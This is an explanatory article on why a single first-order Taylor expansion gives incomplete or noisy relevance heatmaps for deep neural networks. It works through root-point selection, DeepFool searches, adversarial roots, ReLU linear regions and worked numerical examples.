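# Why a single first-order Taylor expansion fails to explain a deep network's output

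## What it means to explain a network by a first-order Taylor expansion

A saliency map, or heatmap, explains one prediction by a machine-learning model. It gives every input feature a score meant to show how much that feature contributed to the output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually view the scores as colours laid over the photograph. If the output for "boat" is high, the highest scores should lie on whatever made it high. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to a small neural network that predicts low strength for a sample of concrete. According to the scores, the sample's low cement content and below-average age lower the predicted strength, while its large amount of blast furnace slag raises it.

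A first-order Taylor expansion is one way to compute such scores. It approximates a complicated function near a chosen point with a linear one, in which each feature has its own term, and those terms become the scores. The method is exact for linear models, but for deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple units, it tends to give noisy or misleading heatmaps.

### The expansion and its terms

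Let f be the output that needs explaining, such as the score for "boat", and let x be the input, with features x₁, x₂ and so on. Pick another input r. Then

f(x) = f(r) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at r) · (xᵢ − rᵢ) + ε

Each term in the sum is the first-order relevance of one feature, which is the slope of the output along that feature at r times the difference between the feature's values in x and r. The remainder, ε, is the part of the output that the linear terms don't capture. As Samek and colleagues point out, a feature gets a strong score only if its value differs from the reference value and the output is sensitive to it. A pixel that is identical in x and r scores zero, however steep the slope.

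The term f(r) is not attributed to any feature. If f(x) is 10 and f(r) is 7, the scores can account for only 3 of the 10. The method therefore uses a root point, an r with f(r) = 0, so that the scores add up to the whole output, apart from the remainder.

What a zero output means depends on the classifier. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) assumes a classifier whose output is positive when an object is present and negative when it is absent. Zero is then the point of greatest uncertainty, and the scores describe what moved the output away from it. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) assumes an output that is never negative, so zero means the object is absent. In its example, a photograph of a building, a good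 root r is the same photograph with the building blurred out and the trees and sky unchanged. The difference x − r then contains only the building, so the surroundings get no relevance.

Both papers call for r to lie close to x, since a linear approximation usually gets worse with distance. Neither divides the remainder among the input features. Montavon and colleagues explain that this is because most of the higher-order terms involve several pixels at once. A term containing the product x₁x₂ depends on both features, and the expansion has no rule for splitting it between them.

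### A linear model, with numbers

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by

f = savings + 2 · income − 4,

with both amounts in tens of thousands, and approves anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with savings of 4 and an income of 5 gets 4 + 10 − 4 = 10. The slopes are 1 for savings and 2 for income everywhere, so there is no remainder, and the expansion is exact around any root. But the model has infinitely many roots, and each gives its own answer.

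| Root (savings, income) | Relevance of savings | Relevance of income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| (2, 1), the nearest root | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| (6, −1) | −2 | 12 | 10 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. Compared with someone who has the same savings and no income, income accounts for the applicant's whole score. Compared with someone who has no savings and a smaller income, savings contribute 4 of the 10. In the last row, savings count against the applicant because the reference person has more savings. We can reject that row because nobody has a negative income, but the formula itself doesn't exclude it. So even when the expansion is exact, the scores depend on the reference point r, and a heatmap shown without r is an incomplete explanation.

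The sums in the last column illustrate conservation, the property that the relevance scores add up to the explained output. Conservation holds for a linear model at every root, but generally not for a nonlinear function, where the sum differs from the output by exactly ε. Montavon and colleagues defined both conservation and positivity in 2015. Positivity means that no score is below zero. They note that choosing the nearest root guarantees positivity for a function with a continuous gradient, because the gradient at that root points in the same direction as x − r. The third row of the table shows an example.

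Positivity assumes that nothing in the input is evidence against the prediction. Bach and colleagues instead wanted negative scores to mark evidence against the object, as the negative score for slag does in the concrete example. A heatmap that satisfies both conservation and positivity must be empty whenever the output is zero. It can still be useless, because the two properties constrain only the sum and sign of the scores, not which pixels receive them. Montavon and colleagues give two useless heatmaps that satisfy both: one spreads the output evenly over all pixels, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel.

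### Explaining a change instead of a value

It is easy to confuse these scores with those of sensitivity analysis, an older technique that uses no reference point at all. Sensitivity analysis scores each feature by the squared slope at the input itself:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ at x)²

For the bank, this gives every applicant 1 for savings and 4 for income, whether the bank approves them, rejects them or finds them exactly on the threshold. The scores always sum to 5, the squared length of the gradient, and this sum is unrelated to the 10 that needed explaining.

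*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector. Squared slopes show what would make an image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car. Similarly, an applicant who wants to raise her score should look at the slopes, which show that changing her income would help more, while one who asks why the bank approved her needs an explanation of the score she has.

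Sensitivity analysis is also a Taylor expansion with a badly placed reference point, as Montavon and colleagues showed in 2015. The reference point r is a tiny step from x, δ times the gradient, in the direction in which the output falls fastest. Expanding around r gives each feature the score δ · (∂f/∂xᵢ)². With δ = 0.01, the applicant's reference point is (3.99, 4.98), where the bank's formula gives 9.95. Of the remaining 0.05, savings gets 0.01 and income gets 0.04. Nearly all of the output stays in f(r), which isn't attributed to any feature.

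The proportions, 1 to 4, are the same as in the nearest-root row of the table, where savings got 2 and income 8. They must match on a linear model because the shortest path to the threshold runs along the gradient, which is the same everywhere. On a deep network, the gradient at x can be quite different from the gradient at the root, and the proportions in the two heatmaps then differ.

### Where the method came from

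Economists had this idea first. Since 1973 they have used the Oaxaca decomposition to split the average wage gap between two groups into a part due to different characteristics, such as education, and a part due to different pay for the same characteristics. The first part multiplies each coefficient by the difference in group means and sums the results, so it has the same form as first-order relevance with one group's mean as the reference point. In *The Taylor Decomposition*, Bazen and Joutard (2013) derived the Oaxaca decomposition as a first-order Taylor expansion and extended it to nonlinear models. They warned that decomposing a nonlinear model always leaves a remainder unless the basis for the decomposition is ad hoc or tautological.

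The economists also knew about the dependence on the reference, which Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016) describe as an index number problem in *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models*. Suppose one group averages 12 years of schooling with a return of 2 per year, and another averages 10 years with a return of 1. The gap in pay is 24 − 10 = 14. If we value the two extra years at the first group's return, schooling explains 4 of the 14; at the second group's return, it explains 2. Their method does not solve this problem, but it removes the remainder by averaging each slope along the straight line between the two group means instead of taking it at one point. The resulting formula has the same form as integrated gradients, which Samek and colleagues list among methods for neural networks.

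Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the expansion to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score. In a linear model, the size of a weight shows the importance of its pixel, so they approximated a deep network by a linear function around the photograph. Their map shows the absolute value of the slope at each pixel, using the largest value over the colour channels, and can be computed in one backward pass through the network. Although the network had learned from image labels alone, the maps contained enough information for the team to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with an error rate of 46.4 percent against 29.9 percent for the winner.

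Simonyan and colleagues' map did not yet decompose the output, because they expanded around x rather than around a root r, and their map has no factor (xᵢ − rᵢ). Montavon and colleagues wrote in 2015 that Simonyan's team multiplies the gradient by the image, but the formula in the 2013 paper contains no such product. Bach and colleagues added a root near x, the gradient at that root, and the difference between the two points. They also argued that the gradient at x is unsuitable for explaining the output's value, because it may point away from the nearest root and towards a local optimum where the output has the same sign as at x.

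The same paper introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Montavon and colleagues then connected the two approaches in deep Taylor decomposition, which makes a separate small expansion for each neuron.

### ReLU networks and a small example

Much of the research on this method concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network computes max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant called the bias. If z is positive, the neuron is on and its output is linear in its inputs. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off, and it depends on x.

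As long as the activation pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function plus a constant. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the input space as divided into a finite number of convex polytopes, each with its own pattern. A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network has one constant gradient. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) collects six common definitions, along with earlier results that became inconsistent because of the choice of definition. Many authors equate linear regions with activation patterns. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) does so by explicitly assuming that two patterns differing in a single neuron never share a gradient. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) mentions an exception in which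 a whole layer outputs zero, so several neighbouring patterns give the same linear function. The constant-gradient definition is the useful one here because only the gradient matters for explaining an output.

Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, all second derivatives are zero. The remainder of a Taylor expansion therefore comes from the boundaries between regions, where the gradient jumps from one constant value to another.

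A network with three hidden neurons is enough to see most of what follows. Montavon, Samek and Müller use it in their 2017 tutorial to compare explanation methods. It takes two inputs and computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
f = max(0, 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.5h₃)

For non-negative inputs, this network computes the maximum of x₁ and x₂. At most one of h₁ and h₂ is active, and their sum is the distance between the inputs. Adding half this distance to half the sum of the inputs gives the larger input. The line x₁ = x₂ divides the non-negative inputs into two linear regions. The output equals x₁ in the region where x₁ is larger, and x₂ in the other.

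At the input (3, 2), the hidden neurons have the values h = (1, 0, 5), and the output is 0.5 + 0 + 2.5 = 3. Although we know exactly what this network computes, it still isn't obvious how much of the 3 we should attribute to x₂.

### What the expansion needs

A Taylor heatmap is trustworthy only if the root is a plausible input that lacks the object but otherwise resembles x, like the photograph with the blurred building. Samek and colleagues warn that in a deep network, the search for a nearby root can end at an adversarial example, an image that looks the same as the original but produces a drastically different output. The remainder must also be small, or the scores describe only a fraction of the output. But a deep network's prediction mixes effects that hold over large parts of the input space with effects that appear for only a few inputs, and a single linear function cannot capture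 the transition between them. Finally, the gradient must be stable so that nearly identical inputs get similar explanations. When Samek and colleagues fed consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to an image classifier, the gradient of the "barbell" output changed much more quickly than the output itself.

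## Why a usable root point is hard to find

A model usually has many roots, as the bank example showed, so the method needs a rule for picking one. Montavon and colleagues proposed taking the nearest. Among all permissible inputs ξ with f(ξ) = 0, this is the one that minimizes

‖ξ − x‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the features of ξ and x. For images, "permissible" means that every pixel has a value that a pixel can take.

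Finding a root point takes some computing, but finding one that helps explain the output is harder. In a large image classifier, the root nearest to x usually looks exactly like x, so comparing the two images explains very little. Roots that look different from x tend to be missing much more than just the object.

### The search

A formula gives the nearest root in a linear model, but finding it in a deep network requires a search that computes the output and its gradient at each step. The problem is also non-convex because the inputs with zero output form a curved surface, perhaps in several pieces. The search can therefore settle on a root that is nearer to the original input than the roots around it but not the nearest overall. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues considered the search too computationally demanding for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two networks that classify photographs.

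A root point may also not exist, because a network's output can stay above zero for every permissible image. Montavon and colleagues kept all biases in their small test networks at or below zero, which guarantees that an all-zero input gives a zero output. Large networks such as CaffeNet can have positive biases, so they lack this guarantee.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a fast search for the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier switch its label. The algorithm replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest point where that approximation is zero, and repeats from there. It is a version of Newton's method for finding roots.

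For the small network that computes the maximum of x₁ and x₂, one jump isn't always enough to reach a root point. At (3, 2) the output is 3 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the linear approximation reaches zero at (0, 2). But the network's output there is 2, because x₂ is the larger input. The gradient at (0, 2) is (0, 1), so a second jump from there leads to (0, 0), where the output is zero.

On a graphics card of the time, DeepFool took about half a second per image for CaffeNet and 0.8 seconds for GoogLeNet. This was roughly ten times as long as a single-gradient attack, but still practical. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged such fast approximations in the 2017 journal version of their paper.

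DeepFool is fast, but the problem is still non-convex, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that their greedy algorithm may miss the smallest change. On LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, DeepFool's changes averaged 20 percent of the size of the image, while those of an older and much slower optimization method averaged 25 percent. The older method had evidently missed nearer points.

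DeepFool also misses the nearest root points. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) lists two properties of a minimal change: shrinking it at all stops it from changing the classification, and it meets the decision boundary at a right angle. DeepFool's change is typically too large, possibly because the method stops at the first misclassified point, which can lie well beyond the boundary. The guarantee of positive heatmap scores depends on the right angle, because without it the gradient at the root and x − r can differ in sign at some pixels.

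In a classifier with many classes, it is also unclear which output should be zero. DeepFool looks for the point where two class scores, such as "whale" and "turtle", are equal, not the point where the "whale" score is zero. A good reason to prefer this is that, if the network turns its scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function, adding 5 to every score moves the roots of each individual score but changes neither the probabilities nor the difference between two scores. The zero of a single yes-or-no output has a clearer meaning. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* describes it as the point where a sigmoid function gives the class a probability of 50 percent.

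### What the nearest root explains

Suppose the search succeeds and the network is linear between x and the root, with gradient w. The shortest way to reduce the output is to move against the gradient, to a point r = x − t·w. The output at that point is

f(r) = f(x) − t·‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared gradient entries. It reaches zero at t = f(x)/‖w‖², so the nearest root is

r = x − f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

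The relevance of feature i is its gradient entry times its change:

Rᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − rᵢ) = f(x) · wᵢ² / ‖w‖².

In the bank example, w = (1, 2), ‖w‖² = 5 and f(x) = 10. The formula gives 2 for savings and 8 for income, as in the nearest-root row of the table.

These scores are positive and sum to the output, so they satisfy both of the properties that Montavon and colleagues defined. But the factor f(x)/‖w‖² is the same for every pixel, so the heatmap is just the squared gradient on a different scale. Sensitivity analysis computes that squared gradient from x in one backward pass, without searching for a root. The pixel values xᵢ don't appear in the formula, so two photographs with the same output and the same gradient get the same heatmap, whatever they show.

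A nonlinear function doesn't escape this result. At the nearest root of a smooth function, x − r is parallel to the gradient at r, so we can write it as λ times that gradient for some positive number λ. Multiplying the two feature by feature gives

Rᵢ = λ · (∂f/∂xᵢ at r)².

If the nearest root lies in the interior of the permissible range, the heatmap is again a squared gradient, taken at the root instead of at x. Choosing that root therefore amounts to a sensitivity analysis of a neighbouring image. The argument does not cover roots at the edge of the range, where some pixel values cannot move any further.

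### Roots that look like the input

The distance to that neighbouring image depends heavily on the number of pixels. Suppose a greyscale photograph has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, the output is 10, and every entry of the gradient w is either 0.02 or −0.02. Then ‖w‖² is about 20, t is about 10/20 = 0.5, and each pixel has to change by about 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to reach the root. That is two or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Each change lowers the output by about 0.0002, so all 50,176 together lower it by about 10, to zero.

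With 100 pixels and the same gradient entries, each pixel would have to change by 5, which is five times the full range from black to white, so no permissible root would exist. If images have enough pixels, then, a network can have a root next to almost every image without steep slopes.

The nearest root gives a flat heatmap in this example, with about 0.0002 for every pixel. Montavon and colleagues gave such an evenly spread heatmap as an example of a useless one. Real gradients vary from pixel to pixel, so a real heatmap would have some structure, but only that of the squared gradient.

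A root that looks just like x is an adversarial example. *DeepFool* includes a photograph of a whale that a network labels "turtle" after a small change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the average change needed was 0.27 percent of the image's norm for CaffeNet and 0.19 percent for GoogLeNet. In the example above, changing a pixel of brightness 0.5 by 0.01 is a 2 percent change, about ten times what GoogLeNet needed. These figures measure the distance to the nearest boundary with another class. The nearest zero of a single class score may be further away, though small effects add up in the same way to help the search reach it.

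Samek and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to small changes that add up over many pixels and to noise in the gradient, which makes the network overreact to certain small changes. The search for the nearest root follows the gradient, so it leads directly to such changes. In the journal version, Montavon and colleagues conclude that the nearest roots of large networks often differ imperceptibly from x, and that a difference nobody can interpret visually cannot support a pixel-level explanation.

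Restricting the search for a root point to permissible pixel values doesn't help, because adversarial examples have permissible pixel values too. The search would need a description of which images look natural and lack the object, and we can't extract one directly from the classifier.

### Roots that remove too much

We could avoid adversarial roots by comparing x with something clearly different, such as a uniformly grey image or the all-zero input. For the photograph of the building, the difference x − r is then nonzero over the trees and sky as well, so they can also receive relevance. Any stones of the building that are the same grey as the reference receive zero relevance. A grey image also need not be a root, since its output depends on the network's biases.

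Some functions have only one root point among non-negative inputs. In the network that computes the maximum of x₁ and x₂, the output is half the sum of three hidden neurons, none of which can be negative. It is zero only if all three are zero, which requires x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Among non-negative inputs, only the origin meets both conditions. At (3, 2) the output equals x₁, but removing x₁ alone doesn't give a root point, because the output at (0, 2) is 2. We also have to remove x₂, although it had no effect on the output at (3, 2). The gradient is also undefined at the origin, because two linear regions meet there.

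Bach and colleagues also considered searching along the straight line from x towards an example of another class, but found this problematic for natural images. Every point on that line is a blend of two photographs, so the first root is likely to show both the building and the other object half visible. They also suggested averaging over several roots if more than one is equally close, but an average of adversarial or nearly empty references has the same flaws as the individual references.

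Samek and colleagues argue that it can be difficult or even impossible to find a root whose linear expansion gives the prediction at x, because a deep network's prediction mixes global and local effects.

A function of one non-negative feature is enough to see how this happens:

f(x) = x + 4 · max(0, x − 8)

The function f(x) = x + 4 max(0, x − 8) combines a global effect, x, with a local effect that appears only above 8. At x = 10 the output is 10 + 8 = 18. The only root is 0, where the slope is 1, so the expansion there explains 10 of the 18. The other 8 come from a neuron that is off at the root and so doesn't contribute to the gradient there. Using the slope at x = 10 doesn't work either. That slope is 5, and the line through (10, 18) with this slope reaches zero at 6.4, which is not a root because the function's value there is 6.4.

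The feature in this example affects the output through both terms at once, and in a deep network a single pixel can feed thousands of neurons that switch on at different points. Samek and colleagues argue this from the structure of such networks and don't measure how often it rules out a good root. The argument has exceptions, because ReLU networks without biases always have a root infinitesimally close to the origin from which the expansion is exact, as Montavon and colleagues point out in their 2017 tutorial. But that root is an almost blank image, which is a poor substitute for "the same scene without the building".

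*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) describes the size of the linear regions as the more general problem. An expansion is sure to be valid only if the root lies in the same region as x, and in deep networks these regions can be tiny. A root that visibly lacks the object will therefore usually lie many regions away, too far for the expansion to be guaranteed valid.

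### The nearest root on handwritten digits

Montavon and colleagues tested the method in 2015 on a task small enough for the search. They placed two handwritten digits side by side in a 28 × 56 pixel image, a target from 0 to 3 and a distractor from 4 to 9. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons to output 100 if a target digit was present and 0 if not. A good heatmap should therefore highlight the target and not the distractor.

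An exact root causes trouble in a ReLU network because once all the hidden neurons are off, the gradient is zero and every pixel gets a score of zero. One approach instead uses the nearest point at which the output has fallen below 10 percent of its value at x. Up to a tenth of the output then remains at the reference point and is not assigned to any pixel.

The heatmaps were reasonable. They placed most of the relevance on the target digit and were more selective than those of sensitivity analysis, which also marked the empty border of the image. But they didn't cover the digit completely, and the scores added up to far less than the output. Montavon and colleagues write that the method "dissipates a large fraction of the relevance". They show this in a scatter plot but don't give a percentage. The tenth of the output left at the reference point is too small to explain a loss that large,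 so the Taylor remainder must account for much of it.

This was a shallow network. When Montavon and colleagues added a second layer of 400 neurons, they described the heatmaps from both the nearest root and sensitivity analysis as noisy and incomplete, and attributed this to the greater depth. In the journal version, which reports only the deeper network, the nearest-root heatmaps place some relevance on the distractor digit but none on the empty background. The output was again larger than the sum of the scores.

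The comparison is limited because Montavon and colleagues were presenting a rival method, deep Taylor decomposition, and judged the heatmaps by eye on a handful of examples. But digits are also an easy case for the nearest root, because the difference between x and its root can be large enough to see. For a small fully connected network trained on the same kind of digits, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had to change an image by 11 percent of its size on average to reach another class, about 40 times as much as for CaffeNet and almost 60 times as much as for GoogLeNet. The test therefore shows substantial losses even where adversarial roots are less of a problem. Montavon and colleagues showed no nearest-root heatmaps for photographs, so the test gives no evidence of how those would look.

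### Blurred, inpainted and generated images as roots

The photograph with the blurred building would avoid both kinds of bad root, since it differs visibly from the original, but only where the building stands. But Montavon and colleagues drew it as a cartoon for an imaginary classifier, and used nearest roots in their experiments. To use such an image in practice, someone has to make it and then check the network's output.

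One way to construct a candidate root point is to cover the object in an image and fill the gap. Samek and colleagues mention this for occlusion analysis, which hides one part of an image at a time and records how far the output falls. A grey patch can create visual artefacts, so researchers have proposed inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hole with a plausible continuation of the surroundings. The inpainted image could also serve as a reference point for a Taylor expansion.

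Finding a root point by inpainting requires us to decide in advance which part of the image to replace, although the heatmap was supposed to show which part matters. If the classifier recognizes buildings partly by the street in front of them, its output may fall only from 10 to 7 when the building disappears, so the inpainted image is not a root. Comparing the two outputs does teach us something useful about the classifier, but it doesn't require a gradient.

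A convincing heatmap would be weak evidence that the expansion had worked. Pixels outside the inpainted area score zero regardless of what the network does, and inside it the difference between the original and inpainted images has the shape of the building. Multiplying that difference by random numbers instead of the gradient would still produce a building-shaped heatmap.

The gradient is also taken at the inpainted image, where neurons that respond to windows or rooflines may be off, just as the local effect was off at the root of the one-feature function. The expansion cannot attribute any of the score to these neurons, although they may have produced most of it. Subtracting the two outputs already gives the exact effect of replacing the whole area. The Taylor expansion only divides this effect among the pixels, and the division depends entirely on the gradient at r.

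A program could also search only the images that a generative model can produce for the one closest to x with an output of zero. This would remove the need to mark the object by hand and would exclude many adversarial examples. Montavon and colleagues' tutorial describes a similar search for the image that a digit classifier scores highest. With only a simple penalty to keep the images close to the average digit, the network classified them with full certainty, but they didn't look realistic. Searching through a generative model, or adding a model of what digits look like, produced sharp, realistic images.

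But the root then depends on the generative model as well as the classifier. Two generators might remove the same building in different ways, one by extending the sky and the other by adding trees, and each would lead to a different heatmap. Montavon and colleagues warn of a related problem in their own search, where a model of natural images that is too restrictive can hide the classifier's failures. The same could happen with roots. Adversarial roots exist because the classifier reacts to faint, meaningless patterns, and a generator that never produces such patterns would give a cleaner explanation while hiding the fact that the network still reacts to them.

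## How the linear approximation breaks between root and input

Even a root that looks right, such as a photograph with the building cleanly painted out, can give scores that don't add up to the output. The expansion uses the gradient at one point for the whole distance between r and x, but in a deep network the gradient changes along the way.

### The same-region condition

If the root r and the input x lie in the same linear region of a ReLU network, with gradient w, the output changes by exactly w · (x − r) from r to x, so the first-order expansion has no remainder. Sixt and Landgraf require only that some path connects x to r without passing through a point with a different gradient, so the region doesn't have to be convex.

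If r and x lie in different regions, this guarantee no longer holds. Sixt and Landgraf write that the error then cannot be bounded, because the other region's gradient may differ substantially. This is slightly too strong if taken literally, since the error can't exceed the largest difference between the network's finitely many gradients times the distance from r to x. But we can't calculate this limit from the gradient at r, the only gradient the expansion uses.

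The expansion can still be exact by luck. Take the function

f(x) = x + max(0, x − 2) − 2 · max(0, x − 3) + max(0, x − 4).

A piecewise linear function with a root at r = 0 has slope 1 up to x = 2, then 2, then 0, and then 1 again. At x = 5 the output is 5. The first-order expansion at r also gives 5, even though the slope changes three times between r and x. Scores can therefore sum to the output even when r and x lie in different linear regions.

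### The gradient along the path

The point r + t(x − r) lies a fraction t of the way from r to x. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

f(x) − f(r) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at r + t(x − r)) dt.

The integral is the average slope of the output along feature i on the straight line between the two points. The gradient is undefined at a kink, but this doesn't affect the integral if the line crosses only finitely many kinks and never runs along one.

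A first-order expansion around r replaces the average slope with the slope at t = 0. Using the gradient at the input instead means replacing it with the slope at t = 1. In both cases, one end of the path stands in for the whole path. For an expansion around r, the remainder is

ε = Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [(∂f/∂xᵢ at r + t(x − r)) − (∂f/∂xᵢ at r)] dt.

The earlier function f(x) = x + 4 · max(0, x − 8) shows how large the error can be. Between the root 0 and the input 10, the slope is 1 for the first 80 percent of the way and 5 for the rest, so it averages 1.8. Multiplying this average by the distance of 10 gives the correct output, 18. Using the slope at the root instead gives 10, and using the slope at the input gives 50.

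In a ReLU network, we can also write the remainder as a sum over kinks. Let s(t) be the rate at which the output changes with t. It is constant between kinks and jumps by some amount Δₖ at each kink tₖ, so

ε = Σₖ Δₖ · (1 − tₖ).

In the example, s jumps from 10 to 50 at t = 0.8, so the error is 40 × 0.2 = 8, which is the part of the output that the expansion missed. Among equally sharp kinks, those nearer the root cause larger errors because the wrong slope applies over a longer distance. If we use the gradient at the input instead, the error is −Σₖ Δₖtₖ, and the kinks nearest the input cause the largest errors. Errors from jumps in opposite directions can cancel, as they did in the lucky example.

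### An output that stops rising

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a very small network to show how the gradient can fail:

f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. Either input can bring the output to 1 on its own, and the output is still 1 at (1, 1), where both inputs are 1.

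The roots of this function form the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, and the origin is the root nearest to (1, 1). The gradient at the origin is (1, 1), so each detector gets a relevance of 1, and the scores sum to 2, twice the output. At the input the gradient is (0, 0), so using it gives both detectors a score of zero. Removing one detector at a time also gives both a score of zero, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, because the output is still 1 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1).

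The output is 1 everywhere in the region where x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, so that region contains no root. Therefore, no choice of root can satisfy the same-region condition for this input.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a linear approximation there gives x a score of zero. The paper's sensitivity requirement is that if two inputs differ only in one feature and have different outputs, that feature should get a nonzero score.

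The slope at the root can also violate sensitivity. The function max(0, x − 10) is flat at 0, so an expansion there gives x a score of zero however large the output becomes. Using the slope at the input can instead make the score too large. Shrikumar and colleagues note that this score jumps from 0 to about 10 as x passes 10, although the output is still close to zero.

A neuron that is off at the input can also matter. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with two features and a neuron that is on at the reference point but off at the input. Switching this neuron off lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, but the gradient at the input is zero for both features.

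### Why second-order terms don't help

Adding second-order terms, the usual way to improve a Taylor approximation, changes nothing for a ReLU network, because its second and higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

The linear approximation can still be inexact, because the gradient can change between r and x. It changes only at the kinks, where the second derivative doesn't exist, so the formulas that express a Taylor remainder through second derivatives don't apply, since they assume that the gradient changes smoothly.

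Smoothing the kinks makes the second derivatives nonzero but hardly improves the approximation. Suppose we replace max(0, z) in the alarm with the smooth function log(1 + e^(10z))/10, which is almost identical except near z = 0. At the origin, where z = 1, the smooth function's second derivative is about 0.00045. The second-order term for the step to (1, 1) is then about −0.0009, while the error it should correct is about −1. The kink is too far from the origin to noticeably affect the derivatives there.

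### How many regions there are

The error depends on how many kinks lie between r and x and how sharp they are. In the standard theoretical result, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) showed that the largest possible number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. A layer can fold its input space so that separate parts overlap, and any kink a later layer adds then appears in all of those parts. If each of ten layers folds a line segment in half, the result has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces. A network with N hidden neurons can have at most 2^N regions, because each region needs its own pattern of active neurons.

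Such networks need carefully chosen weights. One construction produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 neurons, so 34 neurons can produce 1,024 teeth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, and most of the teeth disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that small enough changes to the weights preserve all regions, so networks like this have a nonzero, though possibly very small, probability.

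Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for randomly initialized networks, the average number of linear regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A neuron adds a kink each time its weighted input crosses the threshold at which the neuron switches on or off. Crossing the threshold many times along one line requires gradients that are very large or highly coordinated, so most neurons add only a few kinks.

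Hanin and Rolnick then counted regions while training fully connected networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They counted along lines through the all-zero input and a training image, the relevant direction when the reference point is a black image. The number of regions along each line started very close to the number of neurons, fell slightly early in training, rose again, and never moved far from its initial value. A network with three layers of 64 neurons should therefore have around 192 regions along such a line, compared with a theoretical limit of 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Only some of the 192 lie between the black image and the digit, because the count covers the whole line.

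Hanin and Rolnick found the same pattern in two dimensions. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they counted activation patterns in planes through the origin and two training images. The count was roughly half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training, even when the networks had to memorize random labels. But "few" means only that the count does not grow exponentially with depth. The theoretical upper bound on the average count still grows exponentially with the number of input features, and an image has hundreds or thousands of them.

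Later measurements also show that actual region counts are far below the theoretical maximum. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates the number of regions in small networks with 128 neurons per layer. Going from two layers to four raises the estimate from about 4,400 to 7,060 and the theoretical upper bound from 66 million to more than 4 × 10¹⁵. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) computes upper limits on the number of regions near individual data points. These limits fall during the first few epochs of training and then rise, as in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments.

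*Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) uses a special pretraining phase to force a network to have exponentially many linear regions, because ordinary gradient-based training has no good way to maximize their number. When applied to the last layers of VGG-16, a photograph classifier, the method helped early in training but led to about the same final accuracy.

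### What the counts mean for the expansion

Sixt and Landgraf's remark that tiny regions are the more general problem holds even without exponential growth, because a single kink between r and x is enough to remove the guarantee, and a line with 192 regions has 191 kinks. They base the remark on worst-case results on exponential growth, but we can infer little from those about typical networks.

Hanin and Rolnick also measured the distance from an input to the nearest region boundary. The average was between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons, or 0.002 to 0.008 for a network with 192 neurons. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by two of its 256 levels is enough to cover that distance.

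The roots are much further away. For a small fully connected network, DeepFool changed digits by an average of 11 percent of their size. For a digit made of 100 fully white pixels, whose size in this sense is 10, that is a distance of 1.1, more than a hundred times the distance to the nearest region boundary. The comparison is rough because the two distances come from different networks, and the nearest boundary needn't lie toward the root. Still, it suggests that even a nearby root is usually outside the input's region. Sixt and Landgraf also found this problem with many of the roots in deep Taylor decomposition.

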